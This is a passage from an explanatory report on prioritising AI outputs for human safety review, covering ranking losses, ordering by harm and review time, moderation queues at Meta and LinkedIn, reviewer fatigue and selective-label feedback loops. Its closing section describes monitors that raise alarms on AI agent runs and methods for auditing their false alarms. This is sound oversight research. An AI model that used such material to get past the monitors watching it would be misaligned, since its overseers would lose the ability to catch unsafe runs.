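Their remedy, TopPushK, compares positives with the average of the k highest-scoring negatives. In the example with the stray point, the good ranker's loss becomes 0.5 + 2/k, which is below 1 if k is at least 5. They compared 14 versions of top-weighted methods on nine datasets, measuring the share of positives that scored above the highest negative. TopPushK had the best average rank, 4.2, and TopPush had 5.5. But they tried values of k only up to 20. If 100 mislabelled outputs were at the top of the queue, all 20 of the negatives being averaged could still be mislabelled.

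No one appears to have published an experiment that flips unsafe labels to safe and measures how TopPush responds, so the size of the effect on real data is unknown. Adam and colleagues created noisy versions of two network-security datasets, but they did it by removing some positives from the training data, not by mislabeling them.

Bruch (2019), in *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, compared LambdaMART with a slightly modified version of ListNet's listwise loss, using the same kind of decision trees for both. Across 100 repetitions on two sets of search data, Bruch gave random grades to some of the training documents and tested the rankers on the original grades. LambdaMART's results worsened faster as the share of random grades grew. They also worsened faster when Bruch added irrelevant documents to the lists, and when simulated users clicked on irrelevant results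 more often.

Bruch attributes the difference to LambdaMART's greater complexity. The maximum total pull its formula allows grows with the square of the list's length, while the limit for the modified ListNet loss is 2 for any list. This might favour the ListNet variant for a queue of a million outputs, but the lists in the experiments averaged only about 24 or 120 documents. The random grades also didn't imitate the mistakes people make on subtle cases.

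Partial AUC offers some protection against wrong labels if its range of false positive rates covers only the safe outputs near the cut-off that can affect what reviewers find. The loss then leaves out the highest-scoring outputs labelled safe, where wrong labels are most concentrated. The usual range includes them because it starts at a false positive rate of zero.

The company can also have a second person check the "safe" labels near the top before it trains a top-weighted ranker. If the second person also missed 10% of unsafe outputs at random, checking the 1,460 "safe" outputs in the top 2,000 would correct about 54 of the 60 mistakes there. It would correct fewer if most of the 60 were subtle and just as hard for the second person to recognise.

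## Ordering by harm, urgency and reviewer time

So far, the worked example has treated all unsafe outputs as equally bad and all reviews as equally long. But instructions for making a poison can do far more damage than an insult, and judging a video takes longer than judging a sentence. When such differences are large, a company may prevent more harm if it sorts its queue by something other than the probability that an output is unsafe.

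### Four orders for the same outputs

A company could sort by any of these quantities:

- the probability p that an output is unsafe
- the model's uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%
- expected harm, which is p × severity × reach, where reach is the number of people who will still see the output
- review value, which is the harm that a review would prevent per minute of the reviewer's time

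Suppose users have posted four AI outputs, including one video, on a public site. Reviewing the video would prevent only 50% of its expected harm, because people have already copied it to other sites. Reviewing any of the other three would prevent 80%.

| Output | Probability | Uncertainty | Severity | Future views | Expected harm | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
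| Insult | 95% | 0.05 | 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 1 min | 760 |
| Ambiguous joke | 50% | 0.25 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 min | 400 |
| Medical video | 30% | 0.21 | 10 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 20 min | 300 |
| Scam link | 20% | 0.16 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 min | 2,400 |

The insult ranks first by probability, the joke by uncertainty, the video by expected harm and the scam link by review value. If the outputs differed only in p, expected harm and review value would both give the same order as probability.

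Severity is a policy choice, so reviewers' verdicts can't correct it the way they can correct a wrong probability. If the company gave the video a severity of 2 instead of 10, the video's expected harm would fall to 2,400, and the scam link would rank first by that measure too.

Sorting by harm prevented per minute is a shortcut that can miss the best set of reviews. *Risk Is Not Review Value* notes that when reviews differ in length, finding that set is a knapsack problem, which means packing the most value into a limited space. With 20 minutes and only these four outputs, a reviewer using the shortcut would check the link, the insult and the joke in 4 minutes, prevent 3,960 units of harm and have too little time left for the video. Spending all 20 minutes on the video would prevent 6,000 units. The loss is much smaller in a long queue, where other short reviews can fill the remaining 16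 minutes.

### When to review the uncertain cases first

Sorting by uncertainty is meant for the arrangement discussed earlier, in which software decides whatever people don't review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, trained models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They tested the models on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. A simulated moderator who never made mistakes checked between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the model's prediction stood for the rest. The combined accuracy is then

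model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviews that correct the model

If the model is right 92% of the time, and people review 10% of comments and correct the model in 40% of those reviews, the combined accuracy is 96%.

Sorting by uncertainty gave a higher combined AUC than sorting by predicted toxicity at every budget. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the order helped more than any change of model. But with large budgets, sorting by toxicity corrected more of the model's mistakes per review, which by the formula above implies higher combined accuracy. The better order at those budgets therefore depends on whether AUC or accuracy is used. On the news comments, where toxicity was rarer, sorting by toxicity began to correct more mistakes at a smaller budget.

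Sorting by p(1 − p) would be a mistake in the worked example, where unread outputs go through. An output with a 99% chance of being unsafe would get the same priority as one with a 1% chance, and reviewers might never reach it. Where a moderator must approve removals, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments.

The assumption of a perfect moderator matters most for uncertain cases, since a model may be unsure about a comment because people disagree about it. Suppose the model is wrong on half of these comments and moderators are right on 80% of them, whether or not the model is right. In every 100 reviews, moderators correct 40 of the model's mistakes and overturn 10 of its correct decisions. The net gain is 30 correct decisions, compared with 50 for a perfect moderator.

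### LinkedIn's and Meta's queues

LinkedIn's reviewers used to take items in order of arrival. In 2023 the company described a new system that sorts items using the predicted probability that they break the rules. Search Engine Journal reported that the average time to catch a violation fell by about 60%. According to Social Media Today, the system also decided about 10% of queued items automatically, with precision that LinkedIn considered better than a typical reviewer's.

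Reordering alone can produce a gain of that size. Suppose a queue holds ten items, one of which breaks the rules, and each review takes a minute. Reviewers who work in order of arrival finish the bad item after 5.5 minutes on average. If the ranker puts it second, they finish it after 2 minutes, or 64% sooner. But if the ranker puts it last and new items keep arriving above it, they may never reach it, and an average over only the violations they catch would leave it out.

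Meta's published formula comes closer to expected harm. Avadhanula and colleagues define the value of reviewing a post as

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

Adding a constant to the predicted views keeps severe posts with few viewers from ranking too low. Without it, a post with a severity of 10 and no predicted views has a value of 0, while a post with a severity of 1 and 100 predicted views has a value of 100. With a constant of 50, the values are 500 and 150.

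Severity is unknown until someone reviews the post, so Meta has to predict it from many risk models, each built for a particular kind of violation. Their scores aren't comparable, since a score of 0.8 might correspond to an average severity of 4 from one model and 1 from another. The system divides each model's scores into ranges and uses reviewers' verdicts to estimate a multiplier for each range (5 and 1.25 in this example). It then takes the highest rescaled score as the post's predicted severity.

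The multipliers come from a bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its own choices. It adds a margin to uncertain estimates, so posts flagged by a new risk model can reach reviewers before the model has a track record. The system updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older verdicts less weight. This helped when racist comments with particular emojis spread after the 2021 European football championship final. Engineers added a simple model for that pattern, and the bandit could learn how much weight to give it without engineers having to retrain the other models.

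In a test from 9 to 20 August 2021, the bandit raised the total value of reviewed posts by 13% with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. Meta estimates that the previous system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match that gain. The total covers only posts sent to reviewers, so it doesn't measure harm from the rest.

According to Lykouris and Weng, Meta had about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, when users were publishing 60 billion Facebook posts a month. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and give more of the work to newer AI systems. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. In an early test, these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did,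 with over 60% fewer mistakes.

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report from June that AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) gives the target as over 90% for specific content formats.

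Some employees told the Guardian in November that the change had gone badly, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average can improve while results in some languages get worse.

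As software decides more of Meta's cases, the argument for reviewing uncertain posts first applies to more of its queue.

### The cost of waiting

The worked example treats each day's outputs as one batch, which ignores the harm an output does while it waits for review. Waiting times can rise sharply when reviewers have little spare time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a team with 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Posts took an average of 189 seconds from entering the queue to receiving a decision. Giving the team another queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours, but increased the average time to 1,343 seconds. The team's spare time had fallen from 59 hours to 7. Reviewers need spare time because posts arrive unevenly and a backlog builds up during busy periods.

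Strict priorities can also leave some posts waiting indefinitely. One remedy in the same paper adds a term that grows with waiting time:

priority = probability of escalation + α × waiting term

With a larger α, fewer posts miss the deadline for review, but the posts most likely to escalate wait longer. Another remedy is to reserve a share of reviews for less urgent queues. In the simulation, reserving 40% of reviews for one group of queues lowered the total review value when there were few reviewers, because they hadn't yet dealt with the most urgent group, but raised it when there were more.

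A company can also limit what enters the queue, since each additional post delays others. Lykouris and Weng's rule compares this delay with the benefit of a review. Let r be the expected loss per period if software keeps or removes the post, whichever has the lower expected loss, and let ℓ be the number of periods during which people will view it. The post goes to reviewers if r × ℓ, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1, a post with r = 0.3 and ℓ = 20 goes to review only if fewer than six similar posts are waiting. Reviewers then take posts from the type with the largest backlog, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

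The threshold for review therefore rises when the queue is long and falls when reviewers have time. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average excess loss under this rule grows at most with the square root of the longest period for which posts stay visible. If software decides everything, or people review everything, the loss can grow in direct proportion to that period. If posts stay visible four times as long, the bound for their rule doubles, while the loss from either extreme can quadruple. The result assumes that the company already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. If it has to learn this from reviewers' verdicts, it needs to reserve some reviews for posts whose labels would improve later decisions.

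### When it pays to wait

Sometimes a short delay makes the next review more useful. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) studies posts whose future views are uncertain. A holding cost is the harm an item causes while it waits. In the paper's example, one text post and one video arrive each period, and reviewers have time for one item. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm per period for five periods. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. Half of the videos then cause no further harm, while the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four periods.

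Sorting by current harm puts the new video first, because it causes 3 units of harm and a text post causes 2. Sorting by expected remaining harm also puts the video first. A video causes 27 units in total if it goes viral and 3 if it doesn't, for an average of 15, compared with 10 for a text post. Under either order, reviewers spend all their time on new videos and never reach the text posts, which cause 10 units of harm per period.

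Suppose reviewers instead leave each video for one period and review it only if it goes viral. Every video now adds a loss of 3, but half of the reviews can go to new text posts, which reduces the loss on text posts from 10 to 5 per period. The total loss falls from 10 to 8.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this idea into a score:

probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted remaining views, capped at γ)

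The cap γ represents the effort of reviewing a post later. For example, suppose post X has a 5% chance of breaking the rules and a 10% chance of getting 100,000 more views, but otherwise gets none. Post Y has a 50% chance of breaking the rules and will get 800 more views. Ignoring recent views, their expected violating views are 500 and 400, so X would come first without a cap. If γ is 1,000, X's score falls to 5 while Y's stays at 400. If X later gets many views, those recent views will raise its score and reviewers can check it then.

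In simulations with real YouTube viewing histories but artificial violation probabilities, the capped score reduced violating views by at least 3.6% compared with three orders that platforms use: probability alone, probability times recent views, and probability times predicted remaining views. It also needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours to reach the same level of protection. The method depends on new information arriving before most of the harm has happened, so it can't help with a private chat answer whose only reader sees it within seconds. Reviewing that answer later mainly helps prevent further harm from the same user or the same fault in the model.

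### Finding an error and fixing it

Two queues can catch almost the same number of errors and still differ in how much good the reviews do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about finance and science. The study created the errors and set a score for how easily a reviewer could correct each type. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk of error, and the other ranked them by that risk multiplied by the ease of correction and the severity of the error.

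| With 144 reviews | Sorted by risk | Sorted by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers left after corrections | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Unreviewed errors, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The two queues nearly tie in the first row because both filled almost every place with a wrong answer. With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, any order would leave at least 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But the queues contained different errors, and reviewers could correct about 102 answers in the queue sorted by review value, compared with 43 in the other.

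The last row shows the drawback of sorting by review value. This order brought forward most of the wrong numbers, which someone can fix by checking a table. But in the run that the paper breaks down by error type, it left every answer that overstated the scope of a finding unreviewed, although the researchers had rated those errors twice as severe as wrong numbers.

The size of the gain depends on assumptions about what reviewers can fix. The scores for ease of correction and the test of whether an answer was correctable were both based on the type of error, so they were likely to agree. When the researchers raised the settings behind the ease scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, and 88.8% of wrong answers remained after corrections, compared with 88.1% for sorting by risk. No human reviewers took part. The measure also doesn't count the benefit of blocking an answer that nobody can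 correct. Blocking is often all a reviewer needs to do with an unsafe output, and in those cases ease of correction matters less than severity and review time.

### How the order affects reviewers

The calculations above mostly assume that reviewers are equally accurate throughout the queue, but research in other fields suggests that they may not be. People who see many false alarms can stop taking alarms seriously, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings. Many of those decisions were reasonable, because the warnings were often irrelevant, but clinicians who get used to dismissing warnings can also dismiss important ones.

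A related problem is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments suggested that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report a target, so they also raise fewer false alarms. The effect can occur among experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of cancers in test cases added to ordinary breast screening, compared with 12% when half the cases they read showed cancer.

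Reviewers find unsafe outputs less often as they move down a ranked queue. If 120 of the first 200 outputs and 600 of the first 2,000 are unsafe, the share is 60% in the first 200 and 27% in the next 1,800. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, the share was 2.6% in the 8,000 after that. If reviewers responded as people did in the image searches, they would miss about 7%, 10% and 24% of the unsafe outputs in these three groups. They would miss about 58 of the 600 unsafe outputs in the first 2,000, which would reduce effective coverage from 60% to 54%.

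On these assumptions, a better ranker makes people more likely to recognise unsafe outputs near the top and less likely to recognise them further down. Suppose it moves 100 of the 207 unsafe outputs in the stretch of 8,000 into the first 2,000. The share of unsafe outputs in the lower stretch falls to 1.3%, and the miss rate there rises from about 24% to 28%. Reviewers still miss fewer unsafe outputs in that stretch, about 30 instead of 50, because it contains fewer of them. Near the top, false positives become more likely, since people who expect unsafe outputs may judge safe ones to be unsafe.

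Sorting by expected harm moves up outputs that are unlikely to be unsafe but would do severe harm if they were. This can make unsafe outputs rarer among those reviewed, and so easier to miss. If their share fell from 30% to 10%, reviewers would recognise 84% of them instead of 90%, judging by the miss rate in the image searches. The new order would then have to put about 7% more expected harm in front of reviewers for them to catch the same amount.

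These figures are only illustrative, because judging a paragraph is different from searching an image, and published experiments on moderation queues don't appear to have measured the effect. Kivlichan and colleagues left tests with real moderators to future work.

A company could still take two easy precautions: hiding the scores and shuffling the day's 2,000 outputs before handing them out, so that every reviewer finds about 30% of them unsafe throughout the shift. Shuffling the whole batch would delay the most urgent outputs, so shuffling within blocks of a few hundred may be better.

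If the company reads 10,000 outputs, it could also mix about 660 known unsafe examples into the lower-ranked 8,000, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. This would raise the unsafe share of that group from 2.6% to 10%. If the miss rate then fell from 24% to 16%, reviewers would find about 17 more real unsafe outputs. Using the same 660 reviews to read further down the queue would show them only about seven more, and they might miss some of those.

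## Learning only from what reviewers saw

Every review produces a label, and the company trains its next ranker on those labels. In the worked example, a day of reviews yields 600 "unsafe" labels and 1,400 "safe" ones. The other 998,000 outputs, 400 of them unsafe, stay unlabelled. Because the current ranker selected the outputs for review, the labelled outputs are far from a random sample.

Researchers call this selective labelling. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court only learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring and social media moderation. The problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that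 the data for judging a new system come from the system people want to improve.

### Two ways to handle the unread outputs

The company could train a model on the 2,000 reviewed outputs alone. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained this way estimates only how likely an output is to be unsafe given that someone, or here the old ranker, already found it suspicious. The model must extrapolate to all other outputs.

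They tested the effect on calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where staff choose which calls to investigate and learn the outcomes of only those calls. In one version of the data, which had partly artificial labels, staff were always right about the calls they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on investigated calls still failed to recognise the dismissed ones as low-risk, and this error showed up only when the test data included dismissed calls. A ranker trained on 2,000 suspicious outputs could make the same error because it would have seen almost no ordinary recipes or holiday plans, and it might put thousands of them at the top of the queue.

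The alternative is to label every unread output "safe". According to *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), the standard technique when only positive labels are available is to treat unlabelled examples as negatives. Only 400 of the 998,000 added labels (0.04%) would be wrong. How much harm these errors do depends on which unsafe outputs reviewers didn't read.

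### When the known unsafe outputs are a random sample

Positive–unlabelled learning trains a model on known examples of one class and a large set of examples that could belong to either. Here the known examples are the unsafe outputs that reviewers found. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that these are a random sample of all unsafe outputs, so that each unsafe output has the same chance c of being found. An output gets an "unsafe" label only if it is unsafe and reviewers find it, so

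P(labelled | item) = c × P(unsafe | item)

where "labelled" means labelled unsafe. A ranker trained to separate labelled outputs from all the others learns the left side. With c = 0.6, it learns 18% for an output with a 30% chance of being unsafe, and 12% for one with a 20% chance. Multiplying every probability by the same constant leaves the order unchanged, so the company can rank by the learned values directly.

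To get real probabilities, the company would have to divide the model's predictions by c. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's predictions over known positives that were not in the training data. In a demonstration with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, and labels on 20% of the positives, they got 0.193 instead of the true 0.2. Their proof assumes that any point that looks like a known positive is certain to be positive. If outputs that look like the known unsafe ones are unsafe only half the time, the average prediction is 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the company would estimate 600 / 0.3 = 2,000 unsafe outputs a day, twice the real number.

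Although c is also the coverage in the worked example, this isn't a reliable way to measure coverage without extra reviews, because a ranked queue doesn't find unsafe outputs at random.

### When some harms surface more often than others

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that known positives are often the ones that were easier to obtain or more obvious. The chance of a label then varies from item to item. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* calls this chance the propensity score,

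e(x) = P(labelled | x, unsafe)

where x stands for the features of the item. It takes the place of the constant c.

Suppose two outputs are each 50% likely to be unsafe, but the old ranker surfaced 80% of outputs like the first and 5% of outputs like the second. If the company labels unread outputs "safe", the new ranker learns a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the first and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the second. Any output that had an 80% chance of being surfaced and has more than about a 3% chance of being unsafe would then rank above the second output. Dividing all the scores by an average value of c wouldn't change their order.

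Uneven labelling can still leave outputs in the correct order. If the chance of review depends only on the true risk and rises with it, the product of the two also rises, so riskier outputs still rank higher. Ranking errors start when the old ranker gives outputs of equal risk different chances of review.

### The loop over several days

Suppose the 1,000 unsafe outputs come from three groups, and all other outputs are safe and score zero. The old ranker detects familiar kinds of misuse well but an unfamiliar kind poorly.

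| Group | Outputs | Chance of being unsafe | Unsafe outputs | Share reviewed on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, high risk | 800 | 50% | 400 | 80% |
| Familiar, lower risk | 1,667 | 20% | 333 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, high risk | 533 | 50% | 267 | 5% |

On day 1, reviewers read 2,000 outputs and find 600 unsafe ones, as in the worked example. A ranker that used the true risks would fill the queue with both high-risk groups first, and reviewers would find 800 unsafe ones.

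Each night the company trains a new ranker on that day's labels and treats unread outputs as safe. After day 1 the three groups have scores of 0.40, 0.16 and 0.025, so on day 2 reviewers read all 800 outputs in the first group, 1,200 in the second and none in the third. They find 640 unsafe outputs, which raises coverage from 60% to 64% and precision from 30% to 32%. Although both measures have improved, the new ranker has stopped finding the unfamiliar kind of misuse, whose score now falls to zero and stays there.

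If unfamiliar misuse later grows from 267 to 1,000 unsafe outputs a day, reviewers will still find 640 unsafe outputs a day in total, and precision will still be 32%. Coverage will fall to 37%, but nobody will be able to tell from the reviewers' labels.

Now suppose the company picks outputs for review at random, with each output's chance of being picked proportional to its score and capped at 100%. The table shows the expected results.

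| Day | Top-down: all unsafe found | Top-down: unfamiliar found | Random: all unsafe found | Random: unfamiliar found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 13 | 600 | 13 |
| 2 | 640 | 0 | 657 | 29 |
| 3 | 640 | 0 | 680 | 67 |
| 4 | 640 | 0 | 726 | 143 |
| 5 | 640 | 0 | 798 | 263 |
| 6 | 640 | 0 | 800 | 267 |

Half of the unfamiliar outputs that reviewers read are unsafe, compared with a fifth of those in the lower-risk familiar group. The unfamiliar group's score therefore rises each night, and the group gets more reviews the next day.

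*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) proposed this kind of random selection for insurance claims. In its simulation, the risk of fraud depended on two characteristics of a claim, each with a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigated the riskiest claim kept choosing claims with the highest value of both characteristics. The results for those claims depend only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit them as well as 1 and 1. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimated weights settled on wrong values. They settled on the true values when the insurer instead chose claims at random in proportion to predicted risk.

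Random selection has no drawback in the three-group example only because the other 997,000 outputs score exactly zero. If the ranker gave each of them a score of 0.1%, they would take up about 62% of the reviews on day 2. A real company would have to restrict the draw to higher-scoring outputs, or weight high scores more than proportionally.

The best-known analysis of such loops, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models one police officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area. The officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the share of balls for the second area approaches 100%. If the rates are equal, the final share is random, with odds that depend on how many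 balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

They also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. Crime rates there would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first of two areas, but the model ended up sending 100%. Reports from residents reduce the error but don't remove it. When reports and patrol findings count equally, the researchers' formula gives about 60% for the first area. User reports could similarly reduce the error in a review queue, though a user who asked for a harmful answer is unlikely to report getting it.

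Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, whereas a review queue should concentrate on the riskiest outputs. Sending every review to an 11% group instead of a 10% group is reasonable if the aim is to find as many unsafe outputs as possible. The lasting damage is to the record, in which nearly all known crime comes from one area. A ranker whose queue is reviewed strictly from the top can do worse than the urn, since in the three-group example it permanently ranked a 20% group above a 50% one.

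### Weighting labels by their chance of review

Inverse-propensity weighting counts each labelled output 1/e times, where e is its chance of having been reviewed. An output with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times, and one with a 5% chance counts 20 times. On average this restores each group to its true size, because 0.8 × 1.25 and 0.05 × 20 both equal 1. The ranker's learned estimates for the two outputs, 0.40 and 0.025, both return to 0.50.

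In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel applied the idea to search engines and built a weighted version of RankSVM. Search users are less likely to look at results further down the page, so a missing click there is weak evidence that a result is irrelevant. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that clicks on lower-ranked results therefore get more weight than clicks on higher-ranked ones.

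In the three-group example, weighting would speed up the recovery under random selection. On day 2 each unfamiliar output has an 11% chance of review, and reviewers find about 29 unsafe ones. Each counts 9.3 times, which gives an estimate of 267, the true number. The next ranker would have the right scores, and reviewers would find 800 unsafe outputs on day 3 instead of day 6. But the estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 47, and a single wrong label in this group would also count 9.3 times.

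Bekker, Robberechts and Davis adapt the weights to data with only positive labels. If a known unsafe output had a 5% chance of being labeled, the loss counts it as 20 unsafe outputs and subtracts 19 "safe" ones. It subtracts them because, for every such output that reviewers found, an average of 19 similar ones remain among the unread outputs, which training treats as safe.

Ensign and colleagues correct their urn model on the same principle, by discarding some findings at random. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, the model discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other area. With this change, the simulated patrols moved towards the correct shares. The method also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program.

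None of this works for outputs that had no chance of review. Under the top-down policy, reviewers read no unfamiliar outputs from day 2, so there is nothing to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is the usual situation with selective labels, because some cases look so clear that nobody checks them. A strict top-2,000 queue is an extreme version, in which every output's chance of review is either 100% or zero.

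*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for recovering exact answers about a model's performance from selected labels. Among items with the same recorded features, the chance of a label must be unrelated to the true outcome, and every kind of item must have a real chance of getting one. The first condition is hard to meet in court, where a judge may notice things that no one writes down. It is easier to meet when a company's software picks the outputs, if the company logs the scores and the chances of review. To meet the second, the company has to review some outputs at random. Without assumptions about the unread outputs, the day's labels show only that between 600 and 998,600 outputs were unsafe.

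De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert judgment to fill in missing labels. If staff almost never investigate a certain kind of call, their method uses the staff's implicit verdict as the label. This is sensible when experienced people agree for good reasons. In a review queue, however, the implicit verdict comes from the old ranker, so accepting it would preserve the ranker's mistakes.

Using several selectors may also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that different people choose different cases. A company could run two rankers on random halves of its traffic, so that reviewers see some outputs in one half that they would have missed in the other. According to the paper, the assumptions needed for exact answers are overly strong. Also, if both rankers missed the same harms, those harms would remain unlabelled.

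### Risk estimators and AUC

Another group of methods corrects the loss for unsafe outputs hidden among the unlabelled ones. The safe outputs' contribution to the average loss can't be calculated directly, because nobody knows which outputs are safe. But it equals

(average loss if all outputs were safe) − π × (average loss on known unsafe outputs if they were safe)

where π is the prevalence. The second term removes the part that comes from unsafe outputs.

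A large neural network can make this formula's result negative by memorising the known unsafe outputs. Suppose the first average is 0.010 and the network gives the known unsafe outputs scores of about 12, so the log loss for labelling each one safe is also about 12. With π = 0.001, the result is 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002. A true log loss can't be negative, but training would keep raising those scores to lower the result further. The method in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) prevents this by keeping the estimate from falling below zero.

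AUC needs less correction. In 2018 Sakai, Niu and Sugiyama proposed a way to optimise it using positive and unlabelled data. If the known unsafe outputs are a random sample of all unsafe outputs, the earlier formula for wrong labels applies, with no errors among the "unsafe" labels and 0.04% among the "safe" ones. A true AUC of 0.99 would then be measured as 0.9898, and the better of two rankers would still score higher. Partial AUC is more sensitive to these errors because the unsafe outputs wrongly labelled "safe" tend to rank near the top of the queue.

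Both methods depend on the known unsafe outputs being representative. If nearly all of them are familiar kinds of misuse, the risk estimator subtracts the wrong examples, and the AUC mainly measures how well the ranker recognises what it already finds.

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, let an item's chance of being labelled depend on some of its attributes. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which unlabelled items are positive and estimating how labelling depends on those attributes. It outperformed methods that assume random labelling. But the company would have to know which attributes affect labelling, and the algorithm would still have very little to learn from for an attribute if reviewers had never found an unsafe output with it.

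### Spending reviews on learning

The company can also reduce the bias by adding fewer unread outputs to the training data. Suppose it keeps all 2,000 reviewed outputs from day 1 and adds a random 4,000 of the 998,000 unread ones as "safe". About two of the 4,000 come from the unfamiliar group, where reviewers had already read 27 outputs and found 13 to be unsafe. The ranker then learns a score of about 0.46 for the group, instead of the 0.025 it learns when all the unread outputs are added as safe. The added outputs also give it examples of ordinary traffic. This method assumes that the 27 are typical of their group, and it fails if reviewers read none of the group.

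Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested a similar approach on 12 million real card transactions over 60 days. About 0.2% were fraudulent, and investigators could check 100 a day. Each day the researchers added 1,000 random unchecked transactions to the training data, labelled as genuine. Precision among the top 100 rose by 5.84% compared with training on the checked transactions alone. Precision was highest when they added about 4,000, or 2% of the day's transactions, and fell when they added many more.

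Using some reviews to explore at random did not help. Precision was significantly worse when investigators checked 95 high-risk transactions and 5 random ones than when they checked 100 high-risk ones. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day would find less than one fraud in 60 days on average, so the ranker had almost nothing new to learn from. A few random reviews can still help measure what a queue misses, but they are a slow way to teach a ranker about rare harms. Card companies also have an advantage over the company in the worked example, because cardholders often report fraud that investigators missed.

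More selective exploration may work better. Meta's bandit, described earlier, gives priority to posts whose severity is uncertain. Lykouris and Weng object that such methods choose reviews only for their effect on the current post, ignoring how the labels could improve later decisions. Their algorithm adds a separate queue for types of posts that it might be misclassifying, and reviewers take those posts first. The queue holds only one post at a time, so these reviews can't use up the reviewers' capacity.

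### False alarms from agent monitors

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, study selective labelling in AI safety monitoring. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and a monitor raises an alarm if the run looks unsafe. Across four combinations of monitor and test set, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false. The researchers wanted to rank the alarms so that reviewers saw the likely false ones first. Safe runs are therefore the positive class that the ranker has to find, which reverses the usual roles.

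For each combination, the ranker had 40 known safe runs that had not set off the monitor, plus a set of unlabelled alarms. False alarms are also safe runs, but the monitor rejected them. Yan and colleagues call this monitor-induced selection. A false alarm had no chance of being among the 40 known examples, so inverse-propensity weighting cannot correct for the selection. A ranker that only learns to recognise runs like the known safe ones may copy the monitor's judgment instead of correcting it.

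The method first trains a classifier to tell the known safe runs from the alarms. This roughly locates the monitor's decision boundary. The method then shifts its internal representations of the known safe runs towards that boundary, so that they look more like false alarms. It also reduces the pressure to push down alarms that might be safe. Three models trained from different starting points then rank the alarms. A fourth model trains in the same way, but its loss also rewards matching the order on which the three tend to agree. Finally, the method adjusts the queue using similarities among runs.

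The main test had 510 alarms, 239 of them false. With a review budget of 5% in each combination, reviewers could check 27.

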